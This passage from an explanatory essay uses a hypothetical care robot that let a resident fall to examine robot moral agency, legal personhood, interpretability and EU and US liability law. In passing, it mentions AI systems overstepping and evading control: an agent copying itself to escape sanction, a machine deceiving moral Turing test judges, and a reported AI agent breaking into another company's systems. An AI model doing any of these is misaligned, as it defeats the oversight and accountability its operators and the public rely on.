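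Nobody blames the supply robot, but the exchange reveals the reason and leads to a change in the rule, which is what the family would like from an inquiry. But the supply robot can answer only because it follows explicit rules. Cranefield and Oren want an accountable agent to keep a record of what it knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose one of them, and what happened. The care robot has the images and the motor commands, but no list of options or justification. If its maker added a language model to answer the family's questions, the answers might sound convincing but have nothing to do with why the robot stepped back.

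The robot could still take part in accountability in a more limited way. A second program in the care home could require the robot to explain itself whenever it moved away from a resident at risk. If the robot gave no adequate explanation, the program could call the supervisor, which would have mattered more that night than the explanation itself.

### A person in law

The law can hold an entity liable even if it has no conscience. People can sue a company, for example, although it has no feelings. So even if all the arguments against robot moral agency succeed, a legislature could still make robots legal persons, which could own property, owe money and be sued.

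In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and it also listed other options, such as compulsory insurance.

In an open letter of April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics urged the European Commission to reject legal personality for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Robots with the status of human beings would acquire human rights, and the company model did not fit because a company always has people who direct it. In 2019 an expert group set up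 by the Commission concluded that legal personality was unnecessary for liability purposes, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. The group added that an electronic person would need funds of its own, which would in effect cap what victims could recover.

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that the law could make robots legal persons, but feared that people would use them as liability shields. A company could arrange for a robot to be the party at fault, and a victim who won in court might find that the robot had nothing to pay with. Courts sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, but that takes another lawsuit.

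Some American states have ruled the idea out. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, forbid them to own property and place liability for harm on people such as their owners and developers. A law that only denies personhood does not settle whom the woman's family can sue, but it does prevent the home from claiming that the robot is legally responsible.

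The idea still has supporters. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can combine differently for different purposes. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. An AI could similarly have duties and face sanctions without having the right to vote.

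Leibo and colleagues are thinking mainly of AI agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They doubt that requiring every AI to have a human sponsor would be enough, because sponsors can die, disappear or deny that they controlled what the AI did. They suggest requiring agents to register and hold capital or insurance, and letting courts revoke their registration. They recognise that an agent under sanction could copy itself and start again under a new name, so registration would have to make that difficult.

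### Who would fund the care robot

The care robot is a poor fit for this proposal because the home bought it from a known manufacturer, so there is someone to sue without seizing the robot. A court could still seize it, as it could a ship, but a used care robot that recently let a resident fall is worth far less money than a ship.

The robot would therefore need a fund. Leibo and colleagues cite as a precedent the *peculium* of Roman law, a sum that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with, which limited how much the owner could lose. Suppose the robot's fund has to hold €50,000. If the home credited the robot with €2 for each night it worked, the fund would take 25,000 nights, or more than 68 years, to fill. The manufacturer or the home would have to put the money in at the start, and would presumably recover it through the price of the robot or the residents' fees, so the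 woman might have helped to pay for her own compensation.

If her treatment and extra care cost €80,000 and the robot is the only party she can sue, she is €30,000 short, while the manufacturer has lost only what it paid in. If she can also sue the manufacturer for the rest, she is better off, but the robot's personhood has contributed little, since compulsory insurance could provide the same first €50,000 without it. The robot's personhood would help her most if the manufacturer and the home had both gone bankrupt, because the robot's money would still be available, though a compensation fund could cover that case too.

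Losing the money would not change how a robot with fixed weights behaves, either. Leibo and colleagues hope that sanctions might deter AI agents that own property, and a robot's makers could train it to protect its money. But a care robot trained to avoid paying damages would have an incentive to keep away from the residents most likely to fall.

If the robot were a legal person, the family could sue it alone, and they would at least not have to work out how the designers, the firm that supplied the recordings and the home should divide the damages. But the robot could not speak for itself in court. The home or the manufacturer would have to send someone to represent it, and that person would know no more than the engineers about why it let her go.

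## The view that robots should act only on reasons they can state

Some people would have kept the care robot out of the woman's room. They argue that if nobody can find out why a robot did something, it should not make decisions for which people will want a reason. They would either build robots whose reasons people can read or keep robots away from all moral decisions.

### Known principles and predictable robots

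Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, hold that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies and it applies them deterministically and predictably. Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed this test because it adapted to what Twitter users wrote, and some of them soon had it making racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not predicted. Even a robot that acts well can fail to earn trust. If it compares a great many options in an emergency and correctly picks the best, a bystander who cannot follow the calculation may think it acted wrongly, and has no way to find out otherwise without an explanation.

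Making the care robot deterministic would not help much. If its weights were fixed and it always took the action its network rated highest, it would have let the woman go every time it received exactly the same images and sounds, but her family would still not know why. Alaieri and Vellino's argument depends mainly on explanation, which they think a robot that followed explicit rules could provide.

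They also hold that robots that work out their own principles from experience, as children do, should count as responsible for their actions. But they find such robots hard to trust, so they would assign responsibility to the machines that people have least reason to rely on. Most others who want robots to have readable reasons want this so that a human can answer for the robot.

### Judging by behaviour alone

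People could instead come to trust a learned policy because of how the robot behaves. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. A machine passes the moral version of his test if people cannot tell its moral conduct from a person's, and Berberich and Diepold suggest using this version to evaluate moral machines. The care robot might well have passed on the nights when it walked beside the woman.

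Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, think the moral Turing test is the wrong standard. Because the test rewards imitation, a machine can pass it by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly towards acceptable answers. It might even pass by behaving as badly as people do when it could behave better. They would replace the test with verification. Designers would build the system to represent explicitly the norms it uses to make decisions, so that people could check how it reasons and know from this how it will act.

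Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, add that a machine could pass a test by memorising acceptable responses to enough situations. Nothing would then guarantee how it behaves in a situation it had not memorised, such as meeting a confused woman in dim light.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, make a similar criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an exemplar's behaviour. They argue that people and AI systems need explicitly represented norms to coordinate and reason about morality together. In the care home, an explicit norm would at least make clear whether the robot was supposed to copy the carers' respect for a resident's wishes or their hurry to get to the next room.

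*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) agrees that behaviour alone may reveal nothing about why a machine acted, but holds that AI agents lack the conscious experience needed to act for the right reasons, so an explicit norm would not make them virtuous. Arnold and Scheutz could accept this, because verification requires that people can inspect the grounds of a robot's decision, whether or not the robot cares about those grounds.

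### Safe robots instead of moral ones

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that anyone should be building such machines. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator decides what to do. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly needs training, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

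Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject two common arguments for giving robots moral reasoning. Machine ethicists often say robots need it because they could hurt people, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lawn mowers can also hurt people, and engineers dealt with that by adding guards. The second argument is that complex robots will meet situations their designers cannot foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say people should instead restrict where those robots work. For example, nobody knows which move the Go-playing program AlphaGo will make next, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines both as a response to unpredictability and as a way to win the public's trust. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

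Following this advice, the home might have settled for a pressure mat by the bed, which would have rung a bell without any need to judge whether the woman's refusal counted. The mat might also have prevented the fall, if the bell had brought the supervisor in time.

A robot that helps people walk has to do something when a user waves it away. If its designers make it always withdraw, or always follow, they have made a moral decision about the user's freedom and safety, even if they call the product "safe". Fabio Fossa makes much the same point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of individual replies by machine ethicists and commentators. He argues that if a task requires moral agency from a human being, automating it gives the machine a moral role.

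The group disagree about what should follow. Adam Poulsen would let care robots make moral decisions so that they can adapt to each patient's values, but only in limited situations fixed in advance. Susan and Michael Anderson are glad that machines lack what full moral agency requires, because they want the blame to fall on the people who design and build the machines. Alan Winfield studies ethical robots as a scientific question and remains sceptical about using them in the real world.

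The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that creating a virtuous machine would violate virtue ethics, the theory its makers had built into it. A machine with real virtues would be autonomous, and would therefore deserve some respect in its own right. Yet its makers would have designed it to serve their purposes, such as fighting wars or providing sex, without giving it a say. A just person would not treat another moral agent that way.

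On Tonkens's argument, a company that advertises its robot as virtuous, and means the word literally, may have done wrong by building it. His objection does not apply if the company means only that the robot behaves as a good carer would, and he accepts that virtue ethics may help designers make machines more sensitive to ethical considerations. The care robot is virtuous only in this second sense, so his argument gives the home no reason to return it.

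### A robot that learns reasons

A robot might be able to learn and still have readable reasons. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose adding a module to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The agent's policy still pursues its task, but it can choose only from actions the module permits. The module selects these actions using a "reason theory", a set of rules that link facts to obligations, with some rules ranked above others. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as default rules, which hold unless something overrides them.

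At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts and finds the rules that these facts trigger.
2. It checks whether any next action would fit all the resulting obligations. If none would, it records that they conflict.
3. It looks for what Horty calls a proper scenario. This is a set containing exactly those triggered rules that the set's own conclusions do not contradict and that no higher-ranked triggered rule defeats.
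4. If there are several proper scenarios, it picks one at random.
5. It puts up a "shield", which blocks every action that does not fit the obligations in that scenario, and the policy chooses among the actions that remain.

The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", who can be a person. After a wrong action, the judge states what the robot should have done and why. The robot adds this as a rule, unless it already has it, and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

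A care robot of this type might have two rules:

- δ₁: if a resident refuses help, step back.
- δ₂: if a resident might fall, stay within reach.

Suppose people taught the robot these two rules on separate occasions and never corrected it in a case where they clashed. When the woman waves it away, both facts hold. Retreating and standing still count as stepping back, while walking beside her and offering an arm count as staying within reach. No action does both, so the obligations conflict. Neither rule outranks the other, and δ₁ alone and δ₂ alone are both proper scenarios. The robot randomly picks δ₁, the shield blocks walking beside her and offering an arm, and she falls. On the earlier nights when the robot stayed with her, it had randomly picked δ₂.

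The next morning the supervisor tells the robot that it should have stayed within reach because the woman might fall. The robot already has δ₂, so it only has to rank δ₂ above δ₁. From then on, δ₂ defeats δ₁ whenever they conflict, and the robot stays.

If the maker saves the facts, rules, ranking and choice at every step, the engineers can give the family an answer. The robot registered that she had refused and that she might fall, had no ranking for the two, and in effect chose at random. That is a dreadful answer, but it raises the question of why the designers allowed the robot to settle such a conflict that way. Other mistakes would leave different records and point to different people.

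| What the record contains | What went wrong | Whom the family could ask |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of falling among the facts | The robot missed the danger | Whoever built and tested its perception |
| The risk, but no rule about it | Nobody had taught it this reason | Whoever trained it |
| Both rules, with no ranking | It chose at random | The designers |
| Refusals ranked above falls | It applied the ranking | Whoever gave the correction behind it |

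Such a robot is not predictable in Alaieri and Vellino's sense, since nobody could have said beforehand which rule it would pick. It can still state its reasons, which suggests that Alaieri and Vellino were wrong to link predictability with the ability to state reasons.

The robot's perception is harder to make readable. Baum and colleagues assume that the robot receives the relevant facts as ready-made labels and already knows which actions fulfil which obligation. In a real bedroom, another neural network would probably have to work out from camera images whether the woman might fall. If that network got it wrong, the engineers would know that the mistake occurred there but might not know why.

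A robot can also state a bad reason. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions justified by the reasons an agent has from actions supported by the reasons that actually apply. A robot that ranked refusals above everything else could justify letting the woman go by the reasons it had, but it would still have been wrong.

### Tests in a bridge world

Baum and colleagues illustrate their design with a simple grid, unrelated to Stenseke's BridgeWorld, in which an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it knocks them into the water. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the agent's way to the rescue.

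They left testing for later. In her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a working prototype and tried it in several simulated versions of this world. The prototype learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. She compared it with an agent that learned from separate rewards for moral behaviour and for making deliveries, and considers her results promising. The experiments also exposed limitations of the design, and she lists the neglect of consequences and their probabilities among the framework's weaknesses. This would matter in a care home, where a robot should respond less strongly to a slight risk of stumbling than to a near-certain fall.

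The moral judge in these tests was another program with its own rules, so the results show only that the agent can learn reasons that somebody has already written down consistently. They do not show whether it could learn from people, who may judge less consistently when they are tired or angry.

Dargasz's version also uses different components for different duties. A shield can enforce a prohibition, such as not pushing people off the bridge, but a rescue takes many steps, so she trains a neural network for it. The agent can state why it set out to save someone, but its route still comes from a learned policy. She says that an agent that ranks rescue first, and so pushes one person off the bridge to reach another, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, but they can identify the ranking they object to.

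### How much explanation a robot needs

Demanding a reason theory from every machine that might affect someone would be excessive. Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose minimum levels of interpretability instead. The level required depends on an agent's purpose, and rises with how widely people use it and how many kinds of people have a stake in it. They order the options roughly by how hard they are to build, starting with a plain black box and then a black box with explanations produced afterwards. The next levels are algorithmic transparency, which is a formal understanding of how the system learns or what limits its behaviour, and decomposability, which is an intuitive step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

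| Kind of agent | Minimum that Vijayaraghavan and Badea recommend |
|---|---|
| Black box | Consistent explanations or decisions across the important groups of people in its data |
| Single-purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose | The same guarantees, with explanations as it works or for particular tasks |
| Large-scale, with several kinds of stakeholder | Strong guarantees, with explanations in forms that suit each of them |

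For a robot that only carried water jugs, a guarantee that it stops before touching anyone could be enough. The care robot walks with residents, helps to wash them and responds when they refuse. Residents, relatives, night staff and engineers would each want something different explained, so the robot should meet one of the higher standards. As built, it would fail even the lowest standard if it treated confused residents inconsistently between day and night.

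Vijayaraghavan and Badea also advise against agents that learn their morality entirely from their surroundings, because such agents are more likely to pick up bad principles in a new environment. They want designers to separate moral objectives from performance objectives. That would at least have kept the reward for finishing the round separate from the reward for patience.

They admit that their rules rest on limited evidence, and they do not discuss who is responsible for an agent's decisions. But a minimum standard could also help assign responsibility. An inspector would not have to read the network or discover why the woman fell to find that the maker had sold a robot below the standard.

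### Three hours at a red light

Berberich and Diepold imagine a self-driving car that is still waiting at a red light after three hours. The car can state a legal reason for waiting, but nobody would call this good judgment. They explain that for Aristotle, justice includes respect for the law, but as a mean between lawlessness and blind obedience. Seeing when waiting has become absurd takes practical wisdom, which they think no general rules can replace.

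An engineer would reply that the car needs one more rule. Several American states have a rule of this kind, which lets motorcyclists ride through a red light that fails to change for them. A reason-based car could learn the exception from a passenger. So the example is a stronger objection to a fixed code than to the view that robots should act on reasons they can state.

The care robot shows why a virtue ethicist would not be satisfied. After the supervisor's correction, it ranks preventing falls above respecting refusals for every resident. A few nights later it insists on accompanying a lucid woman with weak knees to the toilet, and she complains that it should have stepped back because she refused. If the robot now also ranks δ₁ above δ₂, each rule outranks the other and the ranking makes no sense. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, but these two complaints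 are consistent, because the women were in different situations.

A more careful judge would say that the robot should have stepped back because a *lucid* resident refused. The robot could add this as δ₃ and rank it above δ₂, if someone had already given it a label for lucidity. But the next resident might be lucid and also drowsy from a new sleeping pill. The virtue ethicist expects such cases to keep arising indefinitely, and some corrections will come only after a resident has fallen or a robot has followed someone into the toilet.

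Berberich and Diepold also doubt that an ethics module added to a machine could work, because they regard moral behaviour as a property of the whole system. They say much of the difficulty is noticing that a situation calls for a moral response. In the bridge world, the labels already mark such situations.

All this is a good case against expecting a complete list of reasons, but a weaker case for doing without a list. A car that had learned when to ignore a red light would presumably not wait three hours at a broken one. But if it hit a cyclist at the crossing, it might be impossible to tell whether the car had classified the light as broken or had failed to detect that it was red.

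### What a hybrid keeps and loses

Alaieri and Vellino, Arnold and colleagues, and Vijayaraghavan and Badea all favour a mixture of explicit principles and learning. In Alaieri and Vellino's version, well-defined rules prevent catastrophic failures and the robot learns the rest. A care robot could have a written rule to stay within arm's reach of a resident at risk of falling. It could still learn from good carers how to coax her, how fast to walk and when to keep quiet, which would be hard to write down. If she fell because the rule was badly drafted, her family could ask whoever drafted it to explain.

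Within the limits of its rules, the hybrid is as opaque as before. It might stay within reach all the way to the bathroom but trip the woman it is helping by offering its arm at the wrong moment. The engineers would again have images, sounds and motor commands, but no reason for the robot's timing.

At those limits, such a robot is as inflexible as the car at the red light. If it counts weak knees as a risk of falling, it will never again let the lucid woman go to the toilet alone at night, however clearly she objects. She could at least take this up with the manager, who would know the rule and could have it changed.

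## The view that victims should be paid without proof of blame

Even a robot whose rules anyone can read will sometimes let someone fall, and a broken hip costs the same to treat whether or not anyone can explain the fall. Supporters of compensation without blame therefore think the injured person should be paid first, and that any inquiry into blame can follow without a deadline. They think those who profit from the robot should pay for the harm it does, as a cost of doing business.

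Paying victims without proof of blame seems fair as well as convenient. The manufacturer gains from every robot it sells, while the residents bear the risk. The manufacturer can also spread the cost of a fall over thousands of customers, which the woman cannot do. Because paying is not an admission of guilt, the manufacturer can owe her money even if Matthias is right that it had too little control to deserve blame.

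### Incentives without a culprit

Strict liability can also make robots safer. Suppose a care robot is worth €4,000 a year more to a home than the next best arrangement, but causes falls that cost residents an average of €5,000 a year, however careful its maker is. Under negligence law, a careful maker owes nothing for these falls, so it sells the robot even though it does €1,000 more harm than good each year. Under strict liability, the maker would have to add €5,000 a year to the price, and no home would buy it. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, while strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether to do the activity at all.

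Opacity strengthens the argument, because a court can find a maker negligent only if it can identify a precaution the maker should have taken. Suppose that training on more recordings of night shifts would cost €300 per robot and prevent €500 of harm from falls. A court might never discover this, because nobody can tell by inspecting the network what the missing recordings would have changed. The maker could find out by retraining the robot and testing it again. If it has to pay for every fall, it will want to do this even if no court tells it to.

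Paying victims without proof of blame only works if the law lets them claim and they do claim. Many people with dementia have nobody to claim for them.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The closest law in force is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It entitles anyone injured by a defective product to compensation, however careful the manufacturer was. In the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, lawmakers call liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

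The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text suggested a slightly later start, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. If the care home bought its robot the previous summer, the 1985 directive still applies.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If one company built the care robot and another trained its network, the woman could avoid the problem of many hands by claiming the whole sum from either company, and the two would have to divide the cost between themselves.

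It is harder to say whether the firm that supplied the recordings would owe her anything. Lawmakers exclude information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product, which suggests that the firm would not. But a component can be intangible, so her lawyers could argue that the recordings became a component of the network.

The Directive does not apply to the care home unless the home substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's consent, for instance by retraining it, in which case the home also counts as a manufacturer. The home's own failings do not reduce what the manufacturer owes, even though the supervisor was two corridors away. The woman's own fault could reduce her compensation, but manufacturers have to allow for how users can be expected to behave, and that includes a confused resident waving a robot away.

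### Defects in a machine that learns

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what this family expected. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what its intended users need, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so the operating manual central to Matthias's argument would give it little protection.

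These rules would make it much easier to decide who is liable for Matthias's galloping robot dog. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't do so if the defect came from software within their control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control. If learning changes a product substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment.

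The European Union recitals would let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. If ten thousand care robots run copies of one network that stopped learning before delivery, they share every fault in it, so a single successful claim could help all their users. But lawmakers seem to have had especially dangerous products in mind, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and a court might not extend the idea to a robot that helps people walk to the bathroom.

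### Proving it without reading the network

The woman still has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand. She could ask for test results, a description of the recordings, and reports of falls in other homes. She could not obtain an explanation of why the robot left, because the manufacturer does not have one.

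Courts can also presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court presumes | What she has to show | Would it help her? |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Only if the manufacturer withholds something |
| A defect | The robot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | Only if there is such a rule |
| A defect | The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Probably not, since no part was broken |
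| A causal link | The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause such harm | Yes, once she has established the defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what she alleges is likely | This is her best chance |

The last presumption applies well to opaque robots. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity. Under them, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or even how its workings make her case hard to prove. She only has to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely.

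Suppose that confused residents fall on 4 in 100 night-time walks alone and on 1 in 100 walks with someone beside them. If the walks are otherwise alike, three out of every four falls by residents walking alone would not have happened in company. The probability that the robot's departure caused this woman's fall is then

(4 − 1)/4 = 75 per cent

That makes the link likely, but a court that normally requires a high degree of probability might not have accepted it without the presumption. The manufacturer can still try to rebut any presumption.

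### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that its own engineers had not read the literature.

An unreadable network does not guarantee this defence, because a tester can discover that the robot leaves confused residents in dim light without being able to explain why. The defence is more plausible for a very rare failure under conditions nobody thought to simulate, though a court might still ask why the manufacturer had not simulated more conditions.

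Member states may keep older rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany excludes it only for genetically engineered products. The woman's claim over the same undiscoverable fault might therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

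### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and another twelve had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly visible progress. Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), a survey by the law firm CMS.

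Germany has since joined the three. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article for small Austrian businesses, reported on 4 December that Germany's parliament had passed a new product liability law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. When the article appeared, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, on which public consultation had ended three weeks earlier.

If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there would have to use the old national law, because a private person generally cannot rely on a directive against a company. Courts must interpret that law in line with the new Directive as far as the national wording allows. The claimant might be able to sue the state for being late, but that would be a separate and slower case.

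National laws may also differ in ways the Directive does not clearly permit. Finland's and Sweden's drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the most useful presumption easier to obtain there. Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### What safety to expect of a robot's judgment

When a car's brakes fail, everyone knows they should have stopped the car. The care robot misjudged whether a refusal counted, so a court would have to decide how good a robot's judgment ought to be.

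If the manufacturer advertised a robot that responds as a good carer would, the court can take that into account and ask what a good carer would have done. But good carers make mistakes too. Suppose that in every 1,000 nights with residents like this woman, the robot's misjudgements cause two falls, while a human carer's cause five. If the court judges the robot's policy as a whole, the robot is arguably not defective, because it is safer than the people it replaced, and the woman gets nothing. If the court judges the decision made that night, almost any harmful mistake is a defect, and the manufacturer pays for both falls.

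The wording of the Directive fits the first approach better, since it concerns the safety of the product and not of each thing the product does, but the remark about unexpected behaviour in the recitals fits the second. A court could also narrow the comparison, because it has to consider the needs of the people for whom a product is intended. A robot might cause fewer falls than human carers overall but more among confused residents in dim light. That would be a sensible basis for finding this robot defective, but the result would depend on how narrowly the court defined the group, which could be as small as one woman on one night.

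Product liability law also gives little weight to a resident's decisions, which a robot that is supposed to be good, and not merely safe, should respect. A good carer sometimes lets a lucid resident walk alone, knowing that she might fall, because it is her decision. If a robot does the same and she falls, its manufacturer may be liable. If the robot instead insists on following her into the toilet, she suffers no injury that the Directive covers, unless the experience causes medically recognised psychological harm. Because the manufacturer pays for errors towards abandonment, in Aristotle's terms, but almost nothing for errors towards bullying, it has a financial reason to train its robots to override refusals.

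Courts could correct this by accepting that people are not entitled to expect protection from risks they have knowingly chosen. They would then have to decide whether the resident was lucid, the same question the robot got wrong.

### The law that the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have covered people who use AI systems as well as those who make them. Courts could have ordered either to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, in some cases before the victim had sued. The proposal also contained a presumption about causation, for which a claimant had to establish that

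1. the defendant had breached a duty of care;
2. the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did or failed to do;
3. what the system did or failed to do had caused the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant showed otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have presumed this only where this was excessively difficult to prove.

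Suppose the instructions told the care home to enter each resident's diagnosis, and the manager forgot to enter this woman's dementia. The manager was careless, but nobody can tell from the network whether entering the diagnosis would have made the robot stay with her. The presumption would have supplied the missing causal link between the manager's carelessness and the robot's failure to stay.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This makes little difference to a claim by the woman against the manufacturer, since the Product Liability Directive contains similar help. But she loses that help in a claim against the home and has to rely on national negligence law. The same is true of people whom an AI system harms without injuring them or damaging their property or data, for instance by unfairly rejecting their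 job applications. The issue came up again in November 2026, when the Dutch member of parliament Dassen put forward a motion about a legal framework for damage by AI models (Dassen, 2026, *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*).

### A safer design in American law

American product liability law is also called strict, but it would treat the woman's claim rather differently. Courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is too dangerous. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked gear, however careful it was. The care robot had no such defect. Its network was what the training produced, so the family would have to argue that the design was too dangerous.

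The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, counts a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Many states require proof of such an alternative. Others, including California, also let some claimants win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test.

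The family could propose the same robot with a written rule to stay within reach of anyone at risk of falling. They would need to know only that this rule would have kept the robot beside her, not why the network let her go. The manufacturer would reply that the rule would have made the robot a nuisance to lucid residents, and a jury would have to weigh the two arguments.

Basing the claim on better training would be much harder. To prove that more night-time recordings would have helped, an expert might have to retrain the network using data and computers that only the manufacturer has. American claimants, however, can demand documents from the other side more freely than claimants in most of Europe.

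### American proposals

In the autumn of 2026 the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubted existing law covered AI agents that act on their own. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had introduced a bill that would have made AI systems products under federal law. This would do more to settle the legal status of the software that controls a robot than that of the robot itself, which is already a product.

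Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, thinks that American law already has a suitable rule. Courts hold people strictly liable for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, because even great care cannot remove the risk. He argues that the rule should also apply to advanced AI, because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. Porcaro wrote after an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reportedly taken nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

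The rule would be very convenient for victims, who would not have to prove a defect. However, a machine that walks beside people is not much like dynamite. If a court put the two in the same category, it would be hard to justify leaving out wheelchairs and stairlifts.

On 30 October, Weil (2026) proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Weil had explained in a 2024 paper that ordinary damages are not enough for such risks because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of having to pay for a larger catastrophe hardly affects it. He suggested that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the greater risk.

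A manufacturer can afford to pay for a broken hip, so the woman's case does not need this remedy. But a smaller version of the argument applies to care homes. If most victims never claim, a manufacturer that pays only those who do will still take too little care. If one in four claims, the manufacturer would have to pay each claimant four times the loss to bear the full cost of the harm its robots cause.

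### Making the operator pay

The care home chose to use the robot, decided which residents it would look after, and saved money on staff. Singh's (2026) review, *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, reports that an analysis for the European Parliament favoured strict liability for operators, graded by risk, together with compulsory insurance, because operators are best placed to manage risks day to day. The Parliament itself had made a similar proposal in October 2020, which would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury.

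The Commission did not take this up, but the Product Liability Directive leaves member states free to make operators liable on grounds other than a defect. Under such a rule, no one would have to decide how good a robot's judgment should be. The woman would have to show only that the robot's operation caused her fall.

Paying without proof of blame is harder to apply here because the robot stopped helping the resident rather than pushing her. A rule about harm that a robot causes has to specify when failing to help counts. If every fall in the robot's presence counts, the home would have to pay even for falls caused by old age alone. If only falls that a good carer would have prevented count, the court still has to assess the robot's judgment.

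Lawyers often use the law on animals as a model because animals, like robots, can be useful, dangerous and hard to predict. In Germany, a person who keeps a pet must pay for any injury it causes, but a person who keeps a domestic animal for work can avoid paying by proving that they took proper care. A care robot is more like a working animal than a pet, so by direct analogy the home would have the same defence, and the woman would again have to argue about fault.

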